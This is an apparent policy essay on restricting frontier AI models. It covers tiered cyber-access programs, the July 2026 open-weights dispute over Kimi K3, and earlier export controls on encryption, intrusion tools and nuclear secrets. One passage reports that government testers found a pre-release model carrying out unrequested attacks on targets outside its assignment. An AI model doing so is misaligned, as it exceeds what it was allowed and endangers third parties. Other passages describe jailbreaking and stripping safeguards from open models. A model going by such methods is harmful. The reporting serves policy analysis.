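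Volunteers who maintain open-source software fare better than they did under Project Glasswing. They can apply as individuals, with a government photo ID and a paid subscription, for Defense Access, which lets them use Mythos models to check flaws reported to them. They cannot get Red Team Access on their own, so they still cannot use the models to build exploits. Volunteers on the cheapest paid plan must also buy extra credits to use Mythos.

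### GPT-6 Astra in September

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Three days later it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had rated one level lower, at "High", to vetted users. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model, and it began releasing Astra on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities, although OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak.

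Anthropic had kept all of Mythos Preview from the public, whereas OpenAI restricted one set of Astra's abilities and let subscribers use the rest. OpenAI's approach limits ordinary users much less, but an attacker with a subscription is already using the dangerous model, and only the safeguards keep them from the restricted abilities. Amazon's report in June described a failure of this kind of safeguard.

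Vetting users also does not guard against the model's own behavior. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes AISI's tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An honest security firm with a fully unlocked model could cause harm without intending to, which is a reason to keep the group of testers small even if every applicant is trustworthy.

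### Citizenship or purpose

Under the June order, an American criminal could legally have used Fable 5, but a Japanese power company's security team could not. The access programs let the power company apply, while the criminal would have to deceive someone to get access. Purpose is clearly the better test for the stated aim of stopping cyberattacks.

Citizenship is easier to verify than whether someone is a defender, though. A passport proves citizenship, but a company that checks whether users are defenders will sometimes turn away honest people and admit dishonest ones. Citizenship is also relevant to the threat when the feared user is a foreign intelligence service, but only weakly, because a service with a large budget can steal an American's account or set up a company in Delaware.

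The two approaches also put the burden of proof on different people. Lutnick's order applied to the whole model, so a student who wanted help with an essay would have had to prove her citizenship. In a tiered program, everyone can use the public version, and only people who want the restricted abilities have to prove anything. A company can keep its service running under such a program, which Anthropic could not do under the order.

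Nationality still matters when access is sorted by purpose. Anthropic considers the legal environment where an applicant works and the risk that a government could force the applicant to hand over access. It also reviews every new application for Specialized Access with the US government. These are reasonable precautions against front companies, but they can also exclude an honest laboratory because of the country it is in. A researcher at that laboratory who needs to analyze malware can still download GLM-5.2.

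## Kimi K3 and the July 2026 dispute over open weights

Hugging Face could finish its investigation because a Chinese company had published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. The same month, a stronger Chinese model started an argument in Washington about whether such downloads should continue. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced that model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day Kimi K3 displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for website coding, a first for a Chinese model. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* puts its score on a composite of about a dozen benchmarks at 57, three points below the best closed American model and six above GLM-5.2.

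*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) dates Moonshot's release of the weights to 27 July, eleven days later. Most of the public argument took place in between, while the company could still have changed its mind.

### From the announcement to the weights

The Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling American models. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that Moonshot denied it and that several AI researchers doubted the accusation was technically plausible. The White House was also considering putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively bar Americans from using their models without a license. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials were considering a ban to prevent a crippling cyberattack and to keep the American lead in AI.

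Beijing also had doubts about open weights. According to CNAS, Reuters reported in early July that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, possibly even barring public release. In a speech at a Shanghai conference on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI secure. By the morning of 24 July, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought both governments had signaled that they would rein in open models.

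American companies organized quickly. On 22 July an association of startups wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 companies that depend on cheap models. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). AI Central's *Cui Bono* counts 25 signatories at launch and more than 270 within two weeks. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, but Anthropic did not. Dario Amodei answered with a post on Anthropic's website on the night of Monday 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights.

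### The letter and the reply

The two texts agree on more than the press coverage suggested.

| Question | Letter that Microsoft published | Reply that Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| Should governments prohibit open weights? | No | No, not as a category |
| Who gains from broad access? | Defenders, who need models comparable to the attackers' | Perhaps attackers, above all in biology |
| Are closed models safer? | Not inherently; a few closed models are single points of failure | Open models may carry more risk, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them |
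| What should happen before release? | No premature restrictions; protections should answer demonstrated harms | Mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed |
| What about distillation? | A normal technique; the law should target unlawful extraction | Governments should stop it on an industrial scale |
| What about chips? | More computing power for startups and researchers | No sales of powerful chips to China |

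The companies concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control at release and modified versions are hard to trace. On safety, they mainly argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect, simulate and respond to attacks, and that many teams will find and fix more flaws than a few. They add that open-source software has shown transparency can be more secure than secrecy.

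The companies argue only about software and never mention viruses, vaccines or biological weapons. Their argument is stronger for finding flaws than for fixing them, because maintainers already had far more reports than they could handle. It is strongest for responding to attacks, which Hugging Face had just had to do with an open model.

Amodei doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, writing, "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true." His counterexample is biology. He worries that capable models could help someone quickly weaponize a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defense would take several years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program that paid for COVID-19 vaccines.

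The slow rollout of COVID-19 vaccines supports the claim about defense. The claim about attackers is a forecast, and the 2025 laboratory trial gives it little support. Amodei presents the forecast as a worry and wants tests to settle the question.

His rejection of a ban would also still let the government block some open models. His earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that independent evaluators test every model above a certain amount of training computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. A developer whose model failed could not legally publish its weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Anthropic's position ambiguous for this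 reason. Amodei praises open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

The main disagreement is about timing, since the companies want rules that respond to demonstrated harm and Amodei wants testing before release. Waiting makes sense for small, repairable harms, such as a wave of fraudulent emails. It makes much less sense for a contagious virus, because demonstrating the harm would mean an epidemic, and the weights would still be public afterwards.

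### Who stood to gain

Nvidia sells more chips when more organizations run their own models. Its largest customers are trying to rely on it less, and Forlini suggests that users of open models could eventually replace them as buyers. Microsoft rents out the computers that run open models. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* observes that Meta's open models undercut its closed competitors without hurting its advertising business. Many of the startups want a cheaper supplier. The president of Replit, a coding company that signed, told Forlini that Chinese models would put welcome pressure on prices.

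OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by revenue, since it sells mostly closed models. Forlini guesses that OpenAI, which signed weeks after the June order against Anthropic, feared a government that decides which models a company may offer. OpenAI has also accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, a practice the letter defends as ordinary. On 17 August, about three weeks after OpenAI signed, its president Greg Brockman warned that open models with near-leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

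Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public. David Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but that he opposed one. AI Central points out that two of his three proposals, on chips and distillation, would protect the investment that companies like Anthropic make in training. The third, mandatory testing, would burden Anthropic too.

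These interests are a good reason to distrust either side's confidence, but they don't affect whether a virus spreads faster than a vaccine program can respond.

### What people can do with published weights

In 2026 Steph Guerra and her colleagues at RAND tested several open-weight models. In an interview with RAND, she said the models' abilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", within reach of many capable actors. She said tamper-resistant safeguards would be ideal, but she was unsure anyone would ever manage to build them. She also warned against reading too much into the result, because getting information out of a model is one small step toward an attack, the whole path is hard to test, and closed models have weaknesses too.

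With some models, an attacker may not need to remove any safeguards. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of them, though it was only a few months behind the leading American models in ability. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test with it. This contrast supports closed models insofar as their refusals stop criminals, but the same refusals can also stop defenders, as Hugging Face had found.

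CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping build exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. But the model seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models. CAISI adds that none of these safeguards constrain people who run the model on their own computers.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a test by Mindgard, an AI security company. Within a week, its researchers got Kimi 2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, to produce instructions for weapons and attacks. They were most worried that the model then kept offering more without further prompting. Mindgard told Moonshot and received no reply. Fluent instructions can still be wrong, as novices found in the 2025 laboratory trial.

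Closed models also help people with bad intentions, but the company that runs them has a chance to notice. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on systems that Anthropic oversees. If the same people had run an open model from Moonshot or Z.ai on their own machines, its developer would not have seen their activity.

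The ability to close and report accounts is the most concrete advantage of hosting in this dispute, although its size is hard to judge. The phrase "could support" covers a great deal of legitimate biology. Someone Anthropic bans can download an open model the same afternoon, so the ban hinders them only to the extent that the open model is worse. Reporting accounts may matter more than closing them, because it gives the authorities a name.

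Releasing the weights also gives up less control over users than the two sides imply. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has. Most users will therefore rent the model from a cloud company, which can monitor and refuse them much as Anthropic does. A group that can afford its own servers avoids these controls, as does anyone content with a smaller model that runs on their own computer.

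Early tests of Kimi K3 gave less cause for alarm than the reaction in Washington suggested. In July the American and British government institutes jointly tested whether it could exploit known flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. A model can score within three points of the leader on a general index and still be far behind at the skill that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

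That gap soon looked less secure. On 14 August, Z.ai said its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If RAND is right about how cheaply people can remove safeguards, stronger controls on published weights will mostly stop people who don't try to remove them.

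### Where a rule could still work

Both sides accept that nobody can recall published weights. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, an American rule could change only who did business with the company. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints.

A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models seems to be the wrong restriction for countering attackers. Amodei argues against it because people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Criminals would go on using Kimi K3 after banks had to give it up. The ban could protect American AI companies or keep banks from depending on Beijing, but neither purpose has anything to do with whether attackers hold an advantage.

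A U.S. rule against publishing weights would apply only to American developers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that such rules would favor closed systems at home and cede leadership in open models to other countries. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to one provider's models controls a capability or only determines who gets it easily and who has to look elsewhere. For hacking, it mostly does the latter, because Chinese open models are only months behind.

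Amodei would act earlier, by restricting the inputs to training. He claims that China makes too few chips to build better models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation still lets Chinese companies get within a few months of the frontier. If he is right, stopping smuggling and distillation would widen the gap and reduce the number of powerful open models. But that depends on distillation explaining much of the Chinese progress. If the researchers who doubted the accusation against Moonshot are right, the company got within three points of the leader mostly through its own work, and stopping distillation would achieve less.

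His remaining proposal, testing, raises practical difficulties that neither text discusses. Tests of an open model need to measure what it can do after people have altered it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for evaluating open models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

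Biology is harder still. Amodei wants "rigorous pre-release testing" to answer the question about viruses, but laboratory trials are too slow for that. A regulator who had to decide within weeks would have to rely on written tests. A strict regulator might then block open models that pose little danger, while a lenient one would make mistakes that nobody could reverse.

Amodei also admits that testing would have to be global, so the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. He hopes developers can make open models safer, and mentions the modular training that Roland and colleagues tested as a way to remove single subjects from a model.

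### Whether limits concentrate power

The companies' strongest argument in the letter is that if only a few firms hold capable models, a breach or failure at one of them affects everybody, competition weakens, and critical technology depends on a few providers. This argument has little to do with attackers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a fuller version of it in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, and argue instead for "resilience", meaning society's ability to absorb harm regardless of who has the models.

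They object that nonproliferation is hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to train models is widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. They also object that it makes society more fragile. When many products rely on the same model, one weakness in it exposes all of them, much as worms spread quickly in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. They would rather strengthen defenses outside the model.

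The June export order cut off every customer at once, which supports the argument by advocates of open weights that access through a supplier is fragile. The Hindustan Times editorial favors open weights partly because they end dependence on a supplier whose government can cut off access overnight. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further, arguing that the greater danger at present is that a government will harm innovation and liberty by favoring one kind of model over another.

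Resilience works much better in some domains than in others. A company can add two-factor authentication this month, but the defenses against an engineered virus will take years to install. Until then, a government that relies on resilience against such a virus is accepting the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports building those defenses more strongly than it supports publishing a dangerous model before they are ready.

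Open weights can also create dependence. Rogin and Frankel report that Chinese models, most of them open, process close to 60% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models. That is almost three times their share in January. Sharma compares this with Huawei's strategy in telecommunications: give the model away, sell everything around it and control what customers depend on. But nobody can take back a model that a hospital has already downloaded, so the hospital depends on the developer only for new versions.

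How much a limit concentrates power also depends on the capability level at which it starts to apply. Amodei wants to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Very few organizations can afford to train anything like Kimi K3, so a rule for models of that size would affect almost no small model developers. The cost would fall on startups that build products with such models and would have to pay a closed provider instead.

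Some of the researchers who worry most about AI escaping human control have a different reason to tolerate open release. Outside scientists need a model's weights to study how it works inside and test safety methods, and public models show everyone else how capable AI has become. On this view, these benefits might justify release even if it led to many deaths. For example, a published model that raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people by a third of a percentage point would cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year. People who hold this view campaign neither for nor against release at that level of risk.

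In their assessment, the harms of release outweigh the benefits once models can greatly speed up AI research, survive and copy themselves without help, or contribute to the design of new pathogens. The argument also depends on a high estimate of the danger from AI itself. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely has little benefit to weigh against the 100,000 deaths. Companies could also provide much of the benefit without publishing anything, by letting outside safety researchers work with the internals of closed models.

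Astral Codex Ten's author, who is neutral on open weights, knows of no safety organization that has made opposing them a centerpiece of its work, although some support policies that would rule out powerful open models as a side effect. TheZvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, thinks this side effect is unavoidable because no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophes.

### What governments did next

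The United States has so far done little to regulate published weights. In August the administration was running a voluntary safety review of new models, though little about it is public. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says the review apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese ones and those of American companies such as Meta. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* finds no American legal tools for regulating published weights. In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers and create an emergency power to shut models down.

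Washington has done more about chips, as Amodei wanted. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November on "remote access", meaning Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad. Sanctions on Chinese AI companies seemed certain in July, but in mid-October The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) still described them as potential.

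The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests giving the leading American companies the antitrust exemption they have requested from Congress so that they can cooperate against theft. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Models would be tested before release, as Amodei wants, and the letter's signatories would still get the open models they want. The proposal's weakness is that users may not want models that are safe enough to publish if Chinese ones are better.

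The biggest change came on 16 October, when China's Commerce and Science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a license to export a model's weights if the model used at least 10^26 operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on one of several measures. Companies had to begin registering exports immediately, before the rules were final. Comments were due by 15 November.

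Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists the categories that the draft would prohibit outright, including AI that often succeeds at writing and running malicious code, evading defenses or copying itself. None of the categories concerns biology, where Amodei thinks the attacker's advantage may be greatest. The Commerce Ministry justified the controls partly by the risk that non-state actors would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, an argument similar to the American one for restricting Mythos. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS sees a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models.

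How much the rules restrict open-weight releases depends on how licenses are granted. The government promises streamlined procedures, including automatic licenses, for open-source exports, but Colville asks whether these will be a formality or a new means of control. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, so Kimi K3 will remain available whatever Beijing decides. ChinaTalk notes that companies therefore have a reason to publish their next large models before the rules take effect. After that, a company could try to avoid the license requirement by designing a model slightly below two trillion parameters, although a model that reached the top ten would still need a license.

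*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft would not restrict access through websites and paid services. American practice is almost the reverse. The June order cut off access to closed models that Anthropic hosts, while the American review apparently does not cover weights that anyone can download. A company in India that built its products on Chinese weights because it feared another order like June's may now need Beijing's permission for its next upgrade.

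## Earlier restrictions on software: encryption and intrusion tools

Governments tried to restrict software exports long before Kimi K3. Opponents of limits on AI often cite American rules that treated strong encryption as a weapon and a 2013 agreement among 41 countries to license sales of hacking tools. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that export controls work reasonably well on physical equipment, which officials can trace, but failed on encryption because anyone could copy the code. It adds that published weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium.

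### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Until late 1996, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the United States listed encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, so companies needed the State Department's permission to sell them abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that strong encryption would stop it from reading those communications, and the FBI had the same fear about wiretaps.

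The rules directly restricted American companies and programmers, and through them their foreign customers. Netscape, the leading browser company of the time, offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 borrowed computers to break a message encrypted by the foreign version in eight days.

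Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for about $250,000 that could test roughly 90 billion keys a second. The right-hand column shows how long that machine would have needed to try every key.

| Key length | When US companies could generally export it | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Before 1996 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | From the end of 1996, with conditions | 9 days |
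| 128 bits | From January 2000, after a government review | More than 10^20 years |

The U.S. government also tried to spread strong encryption that it could still decrypt. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* names the Clipper chip, which the NSA promoted, as the other main dispute of the early 1990s. The chip would encrypt phone calls, and two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key, to be combined when investigators had legal authority to listen. Few people bought phones with the chip, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the spare key while keeping the encryption.

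### Zimmermann and Bernstein

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypts email with long keys. Somebody put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years examining whether Zimmermann had exported munitions without a license, and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules exempted printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of PGP's source code from books printed in America and rebuilt the program legally.

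Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him it was a munition, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment. In 1999 two of three appeals court judges agreed, but the court decided to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew their opinion. The government then relaxed the rules, so the larger panel never ruled. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* covers this and other First Amendment challenges of the period.

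The Bernstein ruling is a weaker precedent for AI weights than for source code. The judges who sided with Bernstein reasoned that programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas. Nobody reads 2.8 trillion parameters that way, so a company that published weights despite a ban would need a somewhat different argument.

### The relaxation of 1996 to 2000

In late 1996 President Clinton moved export control of commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export products with 56-bit keys if they submitted plans for "key recovery" products, which would let someone other than the user obtain the key. Key recovery reused the idea behind Clipper and was no more successful. Meanwhile, foreign companies sold encryption products that American companies were not allowed to export. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman,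 Balenson et al., June 1999) found that more countries were developing such products, with rapid growth in email encryption and private networks.

In September 1999 the administration gave up most of the controls, and new regulations followed on 14 January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the remaining controls were a review before a product went on sale, reports afterwards, and licenses that let the government examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and militaries. Foreign competition, lobbying by American companies and the lawsuits all added pressure to relax the controls, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

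Foreign governments and careful criminals could get strong encryption throughout the 1990s, so the rules failed against the adversaries who most wanted it. The rules probably delayed the use of encryption by ordinary people abroad, which would have helped an agency that collects communications in bulk. The loss to intelligence after 2000 may also have been smaller than officials feared. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the NSA decrypting private networks on a large scale. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) finds the documents consistent with the agency having broken a widely used form of key exchange, but can't rule out other methods.

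### The weak ciphers that stayed

Companies that wanted to sell one product everywhere included weak "export-grade" encryption alongside strong encryption. When the export rules ended, nobody had to remove the weak encryption, and many servers kept it so that old software could still connect.

In March 2015, researchers at Inria, a French institute, and Microsoft Research announced a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker who could interfere with the traffic between a browser and a website could make them use export-grade encryption, then break it. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that more than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable. LWN noted that the NSA's website was also vulnerable.

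Two months later Adrian and colleagues disclosed Logjam, a related flaw in another method of agreeing on keys. Among the million most popular websites, it affected 8.4% of those that offered encrypted connections. Over 92% of the affected sites used one of the same two 512-bit numbers, and after a week of computing on each number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. The 1990s designers had meant keys of this size to be breakable only by the NSA, but after twenty years of better algorithms and cheaper computers, a university team could break them too.

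These figures are for exposed websites, not victims, and an attacker also needed a position on the network between the two ends. The export rules weren't the only cause. The CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) explains that a programming mistake made some software accept weak keys it hadn't requested, and Logjam depended on a flaw in the protocol itself. But without the export rules, there would have been no export-grade option for those mistakes to expose. Browser makers had to fix the resulting weaknesses in 2015, although the policy had ended in 2000, and the remaining harm affected Americans as much as foreigners.

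### Spyware and the 2013 agreement

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces controls on hacking tools to the Arab Spring, when activists learned that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, to add "intrusion software" to its list. The Arrangement can't bind its members, so each writes its own rules.

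The negotiators controlled the technology for developing intrusion software and the products that generate, deliver or operate it, such as the toolkits that spyware companies sell to police forces. They did not control intrusion software itself, because they knew that researchers need to exchange samples of malicious code.

Security researchers said this was still far too broad. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (2014), pointed out that the definition depended on whether software alters the normal execution of another program. Antivirus products do that, and so does Detours, a Microsoft library that programmers use to monitor and patch running software. The controls on development tools would also have covered programs that generate exploits automatically, which researchers use to decide which flaws to fix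 first. They wrote that the drafters had confused a technique with "just one of its potential uses". They proposed controlling software that secretly sends a person's data elsewhere, since spying is impossible without that step.

### The American draft of 2015

In May 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), that made the problem worse. Exporters would have needed a license for every country except Canada. The controls covered unpublished research on software flaws and products that companies buy to test their own networks. Officials would by default have refused licenses for items that contained or supported zero-day exploits. The bureau admitted that it didn't know how the rule would affect business and asked the public for comment.

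Google replied that it would need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands. Martin and Willis (2015), who worked there on export compliance and browser security, wrote that the controls could reach emails, bug-tracking systems and even conversations between colleagues. Google had paid outside researchers, many of them abroad, more than $4 million for finding flaws. Under the draft, a researcher might need a license to tell the company about one. Martin and Willis wanted a permanent exemption for anyone who reports a bug to get it fixed. The bureau had said information about a flaw would not be controlled, but Google's lawyers doubted it.

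The campaigners who had wanted controls on spyware did not defend the draft. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* found that the draft lacked strong and clear protections for research. The department received almost 300 comments and withdrew the draft.

Changing the international text took longer, because any change needed the other members' agreement. American negotiators failed to get it in December 2016 and succeeded a year later. The 2017 version exempts technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. It also exempts ordinary software updates and narrows the control on products to those designed for "command and control" of intrusion software. Katie Moussouris, who would later dispute Amazon's findings about Claude Fable 5, advised the American delegation.

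The United States issued its own rule in October 2021 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Information Security Controls*, 2021). Companies can send these tools to most countries without a license. They need one for many government customers in countries that concern Washington, and they lose the exemption if they have reason to know that the buyer will use a tool on systems without the owner's permission. The bureau found that 120 of the 980 shipments made in 2020 under existing categories affected by the rule would have needed a license. This count excludes the newly created categories, for which the bureau had no direct data, but it is still far from what Google feared from the draft. The rule took effect in March 2022 (Mayer Brown, *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity*, 2022), more than eight years after the agreement it implemented.

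### What the spyware controls achieved

Repressive governments went on buying spyware after the European Union adopted the controls in 2015. Hinck reports that revelations of European sales to Middle Eastern dictators continued. A license requirement stops a sale only if officials refuse the license. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general export license and revoked it in 2016, after leaked records exposed the company's customers. Israel is not a member of Wassenaar but copies its lists into law, and its Defense Ministry approved exports of Pegasus, NSO Group spyware that several governments used against journalists. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on its trade blacklist, which restricted one supplier without restricting security researchers.

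Defenders lost less than they had feared, mainly because the draft never became law, but there were some losses. RCE Security, a security researcher's blog, describes a student who held back details of his dissertation because he couldn't tell whether the controls covered them. In 2015 HP cited the legal difficulty of taking findings out of Japan when it withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for flaws that manufacturers then fix. Nobody has counted the flaws that people left unreported for fear of the rules, and such a count would be difficult. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) reviewed the dispute after the 2017 changes and still found serious problems in defining a cyber weapon precisely.

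### How far the comparison with AI holds

Encryption mostly protects people. The export rules limited what defenders could use in order to preserve the US government's ability to eavesdrop. Their history therefore provides almost no evidence about whether attackers have a lasting advantage in biology or cybersecurity. Someone who thinks the encryption controls were a mistake from the start can consistently support limits on AI models that help make pathogens. The history does provide evidence about whether a government can contain software and what goes wrong when it tries.

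*The Open-Weight Paradox* is right about containment for weights that a developer has already published, but the comparison with encryption is much weaker before publication. One programmer wrote PGP from public mathematics, and it fit on a floppy disk. Very few companies can train a model like Kimi K3, and a government can find them. Chinese developers a few months behind the American leaders are the closest modern counterpart to the foreign encryption vendors of 1999, and they undermine a purely American rule in much the same way.

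FREAK is also evidence that the controls didn't fail completely. Export-grade encryption remained on a third of trusted websites because the rules had shaped what ordinary software contained. The rules limited many people who used whatever came with their browser, but didn't stop anyone determined to get strong encryption. If restrictions on AI followed that pattern, they would offer little protection against a foreign intelligence service but perhaps some against a careless amateur who doesn't bother to look for an open model. Downloading one is easier than PGP ever was, so the effect is probably smaller now.

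The lasting damage came from shipping a deliberately weakened product, which is a different policy from withholding a strong one. A developer can replace a weakened hosted model in a day, but a weakened open model stays wherever people have installed it, and insecure code from any model stays in the products that contain it. It is still unclear whether safeguards or filtering make models write noticeably worse code, and the question deserves more testing.

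The hacking-tool controls are the closer precedent for cybersecurity because they targeted attackers and because attackers and defenders use the same techniques. They became workable only when officials began to consider what a person was doing with a tool, which is also the principle behind tiered access. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was as broad as the 2015 draft, but it had no comment period. Obstacles to reporting flaws would also do more harm today than in 2015, when people still found flaws by hand.

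## Earlier restrictions on weapons knowledge: nuclear secrecy and pathogen research

Nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens are closer precedents than encryption for restricting knowledge that mostly helps attackers. No country has a reliable defense against a large nuclear attack, and the United States tightened its rules on pathogens after someone used one to kill people.

### Atomic secrets after 1946

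The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which covers nearly all information about making atomic weapons and producing the uranium and plutonium that go into them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone who has never seen a government document. It stays secret until officials decide to release it, and the law sets no deadline for that decision.

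The Act also ended cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Britain developed its own bomb, tested it in October 1952, and regained full cooperation in 1958. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 with help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who gave Soviet agents detailed designs in 1945. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two. The 1946 law therefore cut off Britain, an ally, when the Soviet Union already had much of the information it needed.

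### Designing a bomb from public sources

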